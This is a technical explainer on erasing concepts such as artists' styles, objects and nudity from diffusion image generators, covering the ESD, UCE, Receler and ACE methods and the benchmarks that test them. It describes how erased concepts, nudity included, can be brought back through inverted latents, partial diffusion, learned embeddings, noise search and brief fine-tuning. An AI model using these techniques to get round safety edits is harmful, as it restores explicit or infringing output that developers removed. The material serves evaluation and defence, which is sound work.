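# Concept erasure in image generators that resists recovery through images and latents

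## How a diffusion model uses text, images and noise

Concept erasure edits the weights of a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as an artist's style, a person's likeness, a class of object or nudity. Image generators learn from web-scale collections of captioned pictures, so they pick up copyrighted styles and explicit material. Developers can also filter the output or retrain the model on cleaned data, but anyone who holds the code and weights can switch off a filter, and retraining is expensive and only partly effective. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) examined Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open text-to-image model whose makers spent 150,000 GPU-hours training it on data filtered to remove explicit images. On 4,703 test prompts, it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with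 796 for version 1.4.

Most erasure methods change what the model does when the prompt names the concept, such as "Van Gogh" or "nudity". But the erased concept often comes back when the model starts from a picture, from data computed from a picture, or from particular random noise. To see why, we need to follow the computation that turns noise and a prompt into an image.

### From noise to image

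Stable Diffusion, the usual test bed for erasure, has three main parts: an image autoencoder, a text encoder and a denoiser (Kim and Qi, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). The autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into a latent $z$, a smaller grid of numbers that keeps the visually important information, and its decoder turns a latent back into an image. The denoising between these two steps is done on latents. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* because working directly on pixels took so much computation.

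Training begins by spoiling a latent. One draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape and mixes the two:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The timestep $t$ runs from 0, where the latent is clean, to $T$, where it is almost entirely noise. As $t$ increases, $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$ is a network with weights $\theta$ that takes the noisy latent $z_t$, the timestep $t$ and an encoding $c$ of the prompt, and estimates the noise $\epsilon$. Training reduces the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2$.

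A guess at the noise is also a guess at the picture. Rearranging the mixing formula gives the clean latent that a noise prediction $\hat\epsilon$ implies:

$$\hat z = \frac{z_t - \sigma_t \hat\epsilon}{\alpha_t}$$

Changing the noise prediction changes the image the model is denoising toward, so an erasure method can state its goal in terms of either the noise or the image.

Generation runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise $z_T$, and at each step the denoiser predicts the noise, the sampler computes $\hat z$, and then it puts back slightly less noise than before. In the deterministic sampler of Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, known as DDIM, the noise put back is the predicted noise itself (their $\alpha_t$ is the square of the one used here):

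$$z_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\hat z + \sigma_{t-1}\hat\epsilon$$

Fifty such steps are typical. The sampler adds no new randomness, so for a given model, prompt and sampler setting, the starting latent determines the final image. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) also relies on this property. Song and colleagues found that images generated from the same $z_T$ with different numbers of steps shared their high-level features, so the starting noise determines much of the content as well as the fine detail.

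In ordinary use the sampler does not follow the raw prediction. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to work both with and without a condition by dropping the condition at random during training. For a text-to-image model this yields two predictions at every step: the conditional prediction, made with the prompt, and the unconditional prediction, made with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. Classifier-free guidance combines them:

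$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)]$$

The bracketed term is the change the prompt makes to the prediction, and the guidance scale $w$ multiplies it. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a $w$ that is smaller by one.) At the common setting of 7.5, the guided prediction equals 7.5 times the conditional prediction minus 6.5 times the unconditional one, so the unconditional prediction affects every image, however detailed the prompt is. If the prompt is empty, the bracketed term is zero and the guided prediction equals the unconditional one.

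### Where the prompt enters

The denoiser in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, a network that takes image features down through several resolutions and back up again. At several of these resolutions it contains attention layers, in which one set of vectors gathers information from another. The general formula is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

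Each row of $Q$ is a query. How closely it matches each key in $K$ determines the weight given to the corresponding value in $V$. The query and key vectors have length $d$.

In a cross-attention layer the queries come from the image features and the keys and values come from the encoded prompt. Each position in the image thereby looks up the words that bear on it. In a self-attention layer all three come from the image features, so positions exchange information with one another: one part of a face with the rest of it, or a brushstroke with its neighbours. In the design of Rombach and colleagues the two kinds alternate, with a small feed-forward network between them. Text therefore enters the U-Net only through cross-attention. Self-attention still feels its influence, because the features it works on have already passed through earlier cross-attention layers, but it has no text input of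 its own. (Newer generators that use transformers instead of a U-Net mix text and image more thoroughly.)

Gandikota and colleagues generated two similar pictures of a car, one from a prompt containing the word "car" and one from a prompt without it, and mapped what the cross-attention and self-attention layers contributed to each. Self-attention contributed to the car in both pictures, while cross-attention contributed to it only when the prompt contained the word.

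Cross-attention still runs when the prompt is empty, because the text encoder returns vectors for an empty string and the cross-attention layers process them. Editing those layers can therefore disturb the unconditional prediction too, though only as a side effect.

### Erasure by name: the ESD method

The paper by Gandikota and colleagues also set the pattern for erasure by fine-tuning. Its method, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, needs the concept's name and no training images. The starting point is a probability. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights of the original model, frozen, and let $c$ be the concept. The edited model should make an image $x$ less likely the more readily it could pass for an example of $c$:

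$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength. Bayes' rule rewrites $P(c \mid x)$ in terms of how likely the image is with the concept as prompt and without it. A diffusion model's noise predictions stand in for the gradients of these log-probabilities, and the result is a target for the edited model's prediction:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, \varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, \varnothing)]$$

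This is the guidance formula with a negative scale, $w = -\eta$, so the target pushes the image away from the prompt, and $\eta$ controls how far.

In each training step, the model under edit first generates a partly denoised latent from the concept's name. The frozen original then makes two predictions on that latent, one with the name and one with an empty prompt, and the formula combines them into the target. An optimiser adjusts $\theta$ to move the edited model's prediction for the name towards the target. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes this objective as a plain squared error. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 steps with one latent per step.

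A stronger push (a larger $\eta$) erases more of the concept but also does more damage to images of other things. When the concept was nudity, $\eta = 1$ removed 83 percent of cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7 percent, while $\eta = 10$ removed 92 percent and lowered accuracy by 34 percent.

The choice of weights to train matters as much as the target, and the method has two variants that differ in this choice. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and its effect depends on the prompt. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and leaves other painters' styles mostly unchanged. In a small study, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image was the work of a given artist. Imitations by the original model averaged 3.21, and images from ESD-x models with that artist erased averaged 1.12.

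ESD-u trains everything in the U-Net, including self-attention, except cross-attention. (Kim and Qi's survey uses the term "non-attention modules", which is narrower than the original definition.) It erases concepts more globally than ESD-x. When used to erase Van Gogh's style, it also removed parts of that style from images in other artists' styles, so it is poorly suited to erasing a single artist's style. Its breadth helps with nudity, because many prompts that lead to nude images never mention it. On the sexual category of the same test prompts, classifiers flagged 35 percent of the original model's images as inappropriate. With $\eta = 3$ in both variants, the share fell to 23 percent for ESD-x and 12 percent for ESD-u.

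Even ESD-x responds partly to a prompt's meaning, as the text encoder represents it, rather than just its exact wording. When Gandikota and colleagues trained it on paraphrases such as "Famous Tower in Paris", the number of images showing the Eiffel Tower dropped from 79 to 38 on average, out of 100 whose prompts named the tower.

The method is now old by the standards of the field, though researchers still use it as a baseline, for instance in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026). Its general shape has lasted too. Kim and Qi summarise the fine-tuning of denoisers for erasure in one objective,

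$$\min_\theta \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_{\text{erase}}) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c_{\text{target}})\|^2$$

in which the model learns to treat one prompt as if it were another, "Van Gogh" as "artist", say. ESD differs in building its target from two predictions, but the left-hand side is the same: the model's response to the concept's name.

Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) defend this focus on text in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*. They argue that the text embedding is the main source of an image's meaning, so removing a concept from the embedding is enough to keep it out of the image. They add that earlier edits to the U-Net mostly targeted text information in cross-attention anyway. Their position is reasonable as long as the concept enters through the text.

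### Inputs that do not use the name

Four kinds of input can introduce a concept into the computation without any word for it. One replaces the prompt, and the other three work through the latent.

**An image prompt** is a picture that the model receives as a condition. The best-known way to add this ability comes from Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*. An image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, turns the picture into a vector, and a small network expands the vector into four tokens. Beside each of the U-Net's 16 cross-attention layers sits a new one that reads these tokens, with keys $K'$ and values $V'$ of its own, and the adapter adds its output to that of the text layer:

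$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K', V')$$

The image prompt enters at the same depth as text but through separate weights, and it works with an empty text prompt and $\lambda = 1$. Ye and colleagues trained only the adapter, about 22 million parameters, and left the U-Net frozen. They found that the adapter also worked on other models fine-tuned from the same base. An erased model is also a fine-tuned model. Editing its text keys and values leaves the adapter's keys and values unchanged, because text and image attention share only the queries.

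An image used as the starting point for an edit enters partway through sampling. *SDEdit* (Meng et al., 2021) adds noise to a picture up to some intermediate time $t_0$, then has the model denoise it from there. In a latent model, the encoder first compresses the picture, and the noised result takes the place of $z_t$ at that step. The model skips the earlier, noisier steps, in which it would have laid out the scene itself. A larger $t_0$ makes the result more realistic but less faithful to the input. For rough colour sketches, Meng et al. found that values between 0.3 and 0.6 of the full range worked well.

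**An inverted latent** goes in at the very beginning, as $z_T$. Adding random noise, as SDEdit does, can overwrite details of the picture, and Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, describe inversion as the response to that problem. Latent inversion computes from an existing image a noisy latent from which the model can regenerate it. DDIM inversion does this by taking the deterministic sampling step in the opposite direction:

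$$z_{t+1} = \alpha_{t+1}\hat z + \sigma_{t+1}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$$

Repeating this step from $t = 0$ to $T$ produces a latent that resembles noise but encodes the picture. The reversal is approximate because each step uses the prediction at $z_t$, while an exact reversal would need the prediction at $z_{t+1}$. The prompt $c$ can be empty during both inversion and denoising. Inversion is commonly used to edit images, and a latent computed from a picture of the concept keeps information about the concept.

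**The starting noise** also enters at $z_T$, but it doesn't require a source picture. A deterministic sampler maps each starting latent to one image, so some latents lead to the concept more readily than others. A user who controls the noise can search for those latents.

(A learned embedding, a vector fitted to a few pictures and placed among the word vectors of a prompt, also avoids the name. It travels by the text route, however, and so passes through the layers that prompt-based methods edit.)

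All of these inputs change an argument of one function, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$, and the ESD loss constrains that function only where $c$ is the concept's name. Even if the loss fell to zero, the edited model could still make the original prediction for the empty prompt, because the loss does not measure the edited model's output there. Sampling with an empty prompt would then turn every starting latent into the same image as before, including the latents that lead to the concept. In practice all conditions share the same weights, so training on the name shifts the other predictions too, but the loss controls neither the size nor the direction of the shift. ESD-u has the same gap, because although it changes weights that have no text input, it also measures its error only under the concept's name. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about supervising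 the conditional prediction alone, and distinguishes redirecting the path from text to image from removing the ability to draw the concept. The training latents leave another gap. ESD generates them with the model it is editing, so they probably show less of the concept as the erasure takes hold, and a latent made from a real photograph may be unlike any the edited model was trained on.

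## Measuring whether an erased concept returns without its name

Training on a concept's name might still block the other inputs in practice, and Weng and colleagues built M-ErasureBench to test this. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their concepts were the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They tried to bring each class back through text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents.

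They compared the erasure methods ESD, Unified Concept Editing (UCE) and Receler. UCE calculates new cross-attention weights from a formula, with no training loop. Receler trains a small set of added weights, and its training includes adversarial prompts, whose wording is optimised to bring the concept back.

Five short prompt templates and 30 random seeds gave 150 pictures per class. GroundingDINO, which detects objects named in a text phrase, then checked each picture for the erased concept. The Concept Reproduction Rate (CRR) is the percentage of pictures in which it found the concept, so it is equivalent to an attack success rate, and lower is better. The embeddings and inverted latents came from pictures that the original model generated from the plain prompts, not from photographs.

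| Input | Original model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 96.1 | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 95.0 | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding fitted on the erased model | – | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Embedding fitted on the original model | – | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Latent inverted with the erased model, empty prompt | – | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Latent inverted with the original model, empty prompt | – | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |

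Receler's adversarial training works well when the input is text, and it also helps against learned embeddings. It gives no protection against an inverted latent with an empty prompt, where the three methods are within two points of one another.

The last row covers a tester who cannot run the inversion on the erased model and uses the original as a surrogate. ESD's rate falls to 57.3 percent, while UCE's does not change. That fits UCE's method, which changes the response to particular words, so its prediction for an empty prompt should hardly differ from the original's. Weng and colleagues also tried Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the surrogate and got 89.9 percent for ESD, 78.1 for UCE and 90.5 for Receler. They describe these rates as consistently higher than with the matching surrogate, and their explanation is that latents from a mismatched model land where the erasure never trained. But UCE's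 rate fell by 17 points, so this can't fully explain the results.

Adding words to the prompt usually weakens the effect. When the erased model did the inversion, the neutral word "image" gave rates between 70.7 and 77.3 percent. The concept's own name lowered the rate to 57.5 percent for ESD and 59.7 percent for Receler, but UCE stayed at 91.2 percent, possibly because UCE makes the name act much like an empty prompt, leaving guidance little to amplify.

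### IRECE: replacing the concept's region with noise

The same paper proposes a defence that needs no retraining, called IRECE (Inference-time Robustness Enhancement for Concept Erasure). It interrupts sampling once, at timestep 781 on a scale that starts near 1,000, or about a fifth of the way through. At that point it runs a denoiser on the current latent $z_t$ with the concept's name as the prompt and collects the cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each position in the image responds to the name. The maps come in several resolutions, so IRECE enlarges them to a common size and adds them into a single map $A$. A mask $M$ is 1 wherever $A$ reaches a threshold (0.4 in the experiments) and 0 elsewhere. Fresh Gaussian noise $\xi$ then replaces the latent inside the mask:

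$$z_t^* = (1 - M)\odot z_t + M\odot \xi$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes position-by-position multiplication. Sampling resumes from $z_t^*$ with the erased model and the user's prompt. Most of the latent is still noise at this stage, so the new patch differs little from its surroundings and the model can fill it with something that fits the scene. In the sample images, airplanes and ships mostly vanish, while other content replaces cats and horses.

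For latents inverted with the erased model and an empty prompt, IRECE cut the average rate at which erased concepts returned from 92.9 to 35.1 percent for ESD, from 94.9 to 54.4 percent for UCE and from 94.4 to 42.2 percent for Receler. All three reduced rates are still higher than the same models' rates on plain prompts. The results also varied widely by concept, with trucks returning in 9 to 27 percent of images, depending on the erasure method, and automobiles in 63 to 82 percent.

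Both settings involve a compromise. Interrupting too early disrupts the layout of the whole image, and interrupting too late leaves too few steps to blend the patch in. A low threshold wipes out neighbouring objects, while a high one leaves traces of the concept. Weng and colleagues claim that image quality survives, but they support this with example pictures and give no score.

IRECE also needs to know which concept to look for, and it needs a denoiser whose attention maps still locate it. In the paper's main text, the maps come from the original model, so an unerased copy must be available at every generation. In its algorithm, they come from the erased model when the tester has access to it, but erasure methods edit the layers that link the concept's name to a place in the image. Artistic styles are harder still because a style has no region of its own, and a mask that covered it would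 cover most of the picture. The defence is a few lines in the sampling code, so anyone who holds the weights can leave it out, as with an output filter.

IRECE is therefore a sensible baseline. A defence that requires training should do better than 35.1, 54.4 and 42.2 percent on the same test, using the weights alone.

### Handing over a half-finished image

An older audit, which Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) call partial diffusion in *Unlearning or Concealment?*, starts from a partly denoised image instead of the finished picture that inversion uses. They let the original model begin an image from a prompt that names the concept, stop it after a fraction $\psi$ of the denoising steps, and pass the latent to the erased model to finish. If the erased model completes the concept when $\psi$ is very small, they conclude that the method has concealed the concept without removing it.

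Two scores summarise the outcome. Both depend on a small image classifier that learns to tell two reference sets apart: pictures the original model makes from the prompt, and pictures the erased model makes from it. The Concept Confidence Score (CCS) is the classifier's average confidence that a completed image $p_i$ belongs with the original model's pictures:

$$\mathrm{CCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\text{original}\mid p_i)$$

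For an erased concept, lower is better. (The formula printed in the paper for this case has $1-P$ where this one has $P$, which would reverse the direction. But its tables mark lower as better and its authors interpret a score of 0.85 as a failure, so the version above is the one that fits their numbers.)

The Concept Retrieval Score (CRS) measures how closely the completed images resemble what the erased model draws unaided. Let $f$ be the classifier's internal features and $u_i$ a picture from the erased model alone:

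$$\mathrm{CRS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\big(\cos(f(p_i), f(u_i))\big)$$

A higher score is better, because it means the image is closer to the erased model's own output and the head start made little difference. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so this formula cannot give more than 0.5.

The test covered several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with head starts from 0.1 to 55 percent of the steps. ESD-u with nudity erased got a CCS of 0.85 and a CRS of 0.18, and in one example nudity returned after a head start of 8.9 percent. Ablating Concepts, which trains the model to treat a concept as a broader one, did worse on the robot R2-D2, with a CCS of 0.98 and a CRS of 0.04. But CRS depends heavily on the classifier, and with two other classifiers the same R2-D2 model got 0.18 and 0.27.

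*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the audit to eight earlier methods on the larger model SDXL. With nudity erased, CRS ranged from 0.11 to 0.22 and CCS from 0.65 to 0.87. AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts, resisted them better than ESD did, with one attack succeeding 66 percent of the time compared with 81 percent for ESD. Yet its CRS was slightly lower, at 0.11 to ESD's 0.13. So we can infer little from resistance to adversarial prompts about what happens when the latent already contains part of the concept. The paper's own method scores between 0.79 and 0.85 on CRS, above the maximum that the original formula allows, so the paper must use a different scale. CRS values are therefore comparable only within one paper.

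### Steering away from a concept or making it unlikely

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) proposes that erasure works in one of two ways, which may explain why one erased model completes a picture of the concept and another does not. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit changes where a prompt steers the model, so the concept's name no longer leads to images of it, though those images remain likely under the model. In destruction-based removal, the edit lowers the likelihood of those images under any condition. The name still steers the model toward the concept, but the model produces the closest image it still can.

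The difference should show when the concept is reached without its name, so Lu and colleagues ran several such tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten objects and three painting styles erased. They tested UCE, both versions of ESD, and four other methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to be worse at denoising pictures of the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. RECE repeats a UCE-style edit on embeddings that would revive the concept, while STEREO searches for inputs that would revive it and then fine-tunes the model against them.

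The figures below are the percentages of images in which a classifier recognised the right content. Lower is better in the first three columns, which cover the erased concept, and higher is better in the last column, which covers other concepts.

| Method | Learned embedding | Completion after 10 of 50 steps | Extra noise during sampling | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
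| ESD-x | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vectors | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

The completion test again uses partial diffusion. The noise test is new and uses neither a picture nor an optimised input. It adds more random noise than usual after each denoising step, so the latent varies more widely, and keeps the best of several attempts. If an edit has only diverted the usual denoising path away from the concept, the extra noise may let the latent reach it by another path. In one case where "church" had been erased, this test recovered the concept although two optimised attacks had failed.

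The methods near the top of the table behave as if they avoid the concept, while gradient ascent behaves as if it destroys it. The images that replace the concept also fit this distinction. Gradient ascent and task vectors tend to produce one consistent substitute, while ESD produces varied images, much as it would for an empty prompt. But some results don't fit the division neatly. With STEREO, only 3.2 percent of concepts returned after a head start of five steps, and 21.2 percent returned after ten. RECE looks fairly strong against one adversarial prompt attack (7.2 percent) but weak on completion.

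The last column shows that the three methods that best resist all these tests also do the most damage to other content. This damage makes their low scores harder to interpret, because a model that has become worse at drawing everything will also fail to complete an erased concept. Lu and colleagues see a tension between erasing a concept thoroughly and limiting side effects, and their results support that for the methods they tested. The results don't show whether a more careful method could avoid this tension.

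Another way to test whether a concept returns is to change the weights slightly and leave the inputs alone. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) erased ten objects with ESD and with UCE, then briefly fine-tuned each erased model either on a few pictures of the object or with ESD's training target reversed. A classifier recognised the objects in 74.9 percent of the original model's images. For ESD, recognition fell to 0.5 percent after erasure and rose to 47.0 percent with the pictures and 76.7 percent with the reversed target. For UCE, it fell to 11.2 percent and rose to 58.3 and 48.8 percent, respectively.

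Liu and Zhang conclude that the concept lay dormant. Their result with pictures is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because fine-tuning on a few pictures is also the standard way to teach a model something new, and they did not compare the result with one for an object the model had never seen. *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George, Dasaraju and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by showing that erased concepts revive even after fine-tuning on general or unrelated prompts, from which the model could hardly have learned the concepts anew.

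### False positives and pictures carried in the latent

Nearly all these numbers come from an automatic detector, and detectors make mistakes. Suppose the detector finds the concept in a share $h$ of the images that contain it and wrongly reports it in a share $f$ of those that don't. Then a measured rate $m$ corresponds to a true rate of

$$r = \frac{m - f}{h - f}$$

Weng and colleagues give no false-positive rate, so $f = 0.10$ is assumed here for illustration, with $h = 0.96$, roughly what GroundingDINO scored on the original model's pictures. A measured rate of 94 percent then means a true rate of about 98 percent, which doesn't change the conclusion, but a measured 15 percent means a true rate of only about 6 percent. False positives therefore matter most at low rates, where good defences are compared with one another.

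After erasure with Receler, a detector still found automobiles in 50.7 percent of images generated from plain prompts, compared with 2.0 percent for dogs. The researchers suggest that cars vary so much in appearance that the class is hard to suppress. But the erased model may instead have drawn vans and trucks that the detector accepted as automobiles, and the published rates cannot separate the two explanations. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) shows that images with similar classifier scores can differ in how much of the concept a person sees, and argues for also examining a model's internal representations, as audits with sparse autoencoders do. A rate of zero may also come from a model that no longer works. When Deng and colleagues erased several objects at once from SDXL, UCE and RECE both reached zero because the edited models had collapsed, which is one reason to benchmark side effects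 separately.

The other fault is that a latent made from a picture may carry that picture into the output. Lu and colleagues' inpainting test, in which the model fills a hole in a picture of the concept, shows this clearly. Recognition stayed between 61.7 and 69.1 percent for every method, including those that resisted everything else, because the classifier was given the whole image, most of which was the original picture.

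With inverted latents the effect is less visible but can be calculated. Take one step of DDIM inversion, from $z_t$ to $z_{t+1}$, followed by the sampling step that should undo it. Let $e$ be the model's noise prediction at $z_t$ and $e'$ its prediction at $z_{t+1}$, both with an empty prompt. If $z'_t$ is the latent that comes back, substituting one formula into the other gives

$$z'_t - z_t = \left(\frac{\alpha_t\,\sigma_{t+1}}{\alpha_{t+1}} - \sigma_t\right)(e - e')$$

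The error depends on how much the prediction changes between two neighbouring points, not on how accurate the prediction is. A denoiser that had learned nothing and returned the same fixed pattern for every input would have $e = e'$ and reproduce every picture perfectly. For any reasonably smooth model, the error shrinks towards zero as the steps get smaller.

When the erased model performs both the inversion and the sampling, it should reproduce the source picture whether or not it retains the concept. The rates of 92.9 to 94.9 percent in M-ErasureBench are close to the 96.1 percent that the detector found in the source pictures, as we would expect from reconstruction alone. These rates show that an editing tool built on an erased model can output the concept, which for some purposes is the harm to prevent, but they are poor evidence that the model retains the concept.

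The surrogate test is more informative because the original model computes the latent, and the erased model can retrace the path only to the extent that its empty-prompt predictions still agree with the original's. UCE's result of 95.2 percent suggests that its predictions agree almost everywhere, while ESD's 57.3 percent suggests that training on the name shifted its predictions considerably.

Running the same test on content the model never learned would show how much of a high recovery rate is reconstruction from the latent. If pictures of an unknown object return as often as pictures of the erased one, the test is measuring information already in the latent. M-ErasureBench has no such control, but Sen Sharma and colleagues ran something close to one. They fine-tuned two copies of Stable Diffusion on flower pictures, one with desert roses and one without, and had the second model finish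 desert roses that the first had partly generated. When the first model had completed 55 percent of the steps, the second drew desert roses as well. When it had completed fewer, the second model's images became more abstract. The control is imperfect because it covers a single class and Stable Diffusion had probably seen the flower in its original training. Still, it suggests giving less weight to recoveries that start late in the generation process and more to those that start after only a tenth or a fifth of the steps, as in the tests by Lu and colleagues.

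The same control is needed for text-free inversion probes such as TINA+, which search for a latent that makes the erased model produce the concept under an empty prompt. It would also help to report how typical that latent is of random draws. If the concept returns only from latents that a random draw would practically never produce, then it has become unlikely under the model in Lu and colleagues' sense, even though a search can still find it.

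## Changing the prediction the model makes without a prompt

An erasure method that trains only on the concept's name does not control what the model predicts for an empty prompt. *ACE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trains that prediction as well, to close a loophole in image editing. Wang and colleagues erased Pikachu from Stable Diffusion with ESD, then used the erased model to add sunglasses to an existing picture of Pikachu, and the result still showed Pikachu, now in sunglasses. ESD's erasure responds to the name, which the instruction "Add sunglasses" does not contain.

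Anti-Editing Concept Erasure (ACE) keeps ESD's loss and adds another for the unconditional prediction. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) also pairs an ESD-like loss with a separate one for this prediction. Changing the unconditional prediction is attractive because every guided generation uses it. But it has a negative coefficient at ordinary guidance scales, so the direction of the change must be chosen carefully.

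### How a change passes through guidance

Because the guidance formula is linear, an edit that changes the conditional prediction by $\Delta_c$ and the unconditional prediction by $\Delta_u$ changes the guided prediction by

$$\tilde\Delta = w\,\Delta_c + (1-w)\,\Delta_u$$

At $w = 7.5$ this is $7.5\,\Delta_c - 6.5\,\Delta_u$. For any scale above 1, a change in the unconditional prediction pushes the guided output in the opposite direction. So one way to push guided images away from Pikachu is to move the unconditional prediction towards Pikachu.

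At $w = 1$ the second term vanishes, so the change to the unconditional prediction has no effect. With an empty prompt the two predictions are the same, so $\Delta_c = \Delta_u$ and the output changes by $\Delta_u$ at any scale. The edit that pushed guided images away from Pikachu therefore pulls images generated with an empty prompt towards him.

The same result holds in terms of probability. As Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models*, explain, guidance aims at images $x$ with probability proportional to

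$$p(x)^{1-w}\,p(x \mid c)^{w}$$

At $w = 7.5$ the exponent on $p(x)$ is $-6.5$, so guidance penalises images that are likely under the model without a prompt. It also multiplies errors in the unconditional prediction by 6.5. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model for a new kind of input often degrades its unconditional prediction, which makes its prompted images worse. They replaced the unconditional prediction of Versatile Diffusion, a model that generates variations of an image, with that of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and changed nothing else. This lowered FID, the distance from a reference set of images, from 8.38 to 6.68.

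### The targets and losses in ACE

Let $g$ be the change that the concept's name makes to the original model's prediction:

$$g = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, \varnothing)$$

In this notation, ESD's target is $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, \varnothing) - \eta_c\, g$. ACE's new target, called unconditional erasure guidance, has a plus sign:

$$\tilde\epsilon_u = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, \varnothing) + \eta_u\, g, \qquad L_{\text{Unc}} = \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) - \tilde\epsilon_u\|^2$$

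Wang and colleagues set both strengths to 3. The new target is then exactly the original model's guided prediction for "Pikachu" at a scale of 3. The edited model learns to treat an empty prompt as a request for Pikachu, so that guidance will steer away from him. The supplement to *ACE* (2025) derives the guided result and finds the term $\eta_u(1-w)\,g$, which points away from the concept only if $w > 1$, as the derivation assumes. (A later line of the derivation swaps the concept and the user's prompt, but the lines on either side of it agree with the sign given here.)

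This works only if the predictions for other prompts stay where they were. Suppose that training the empty prompt drags the prediction for "sunglasses" along by a fraction $k$ of $\Delta_u$. The guided change is then

$$\tilde\Delta = [1 - w(1-k)]\,\Delta_u$$

The change in the guided prediction opposes $\Delta_u$ only while $k$, the fraction of $\Delta_u$ that leaks into the conditional prediction, is below $1 - 1/w$. This threshold is 0.87 at a guidance scale $w$ of 7.5 but 0.33 at 1.5. If $k$ is higher, the edit makes the concept more likely. Wang and colleagues report a milder form of this problem, in which training on a small dataset overfits, the new guidance spreads into the conditional predictions, and erasure is incomplete.

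Their remedy is a prior constraint, a retention loss on related concepts. A language model lists concepts close to the target, and training holds the model's response to each one, $c_p$, at its original value:

$$L_{\text{Cons}} = \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_p) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c_p)\|^2$$

The list has 30 entries. For cartoon characters it includes Garfield, Batman and Bugs Bunny. A list of 50 brought only minor gains.

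The last ingredient is a correction to the unconditional target. With $g_p$ defined like $g$ but for the related concept, the target becomes

$$\tilde\epsilon_{pu} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, \varnothing) + \eta_u\, g - \eta_p\,\gamma_p\, g_p$$

The weight $\gamma_p$ is the CLIP similarity between a picture of the target and the related concept's name, divided by the similarity between that picture and the target's own name. Because $c_p$ changes from step to step, the squared error pulls the model towards an average over the list of related concepts. As a result, when $\eta_p$ is close to $\eta_u$, the features the target shares with those concepts, such as being a cartoon, largely cancel, leaving the features that distinguish the target.

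Each training step runs as follows:

1. Starting from random noise, the sampler produces a partly denoised latent $z_t$ from the concept's name. The supplement's text assigns this job to the original model at a guidance scale of 3, while its algorithm assigns it to the model under edit.
2. The frozen original predicts the noise in $z_t$ for the concept's name, for sampled related concepts and for an empty prompt. These predictions give $g$ and $g_p$, and from them the targets.
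3. The edited model makes its own predictions for the same inputs. An optimiser reduces $\lambda_{\text{PUnc}}L_{\text{PUnc}} + \lambda_{\text{Cons}}L_{\text{Cons}} + \lambda_{\text{ESD}}L_{\text{ESD}}$, where $L_{\text{PUnc}}$ is the unconditional loss with the corrected target.

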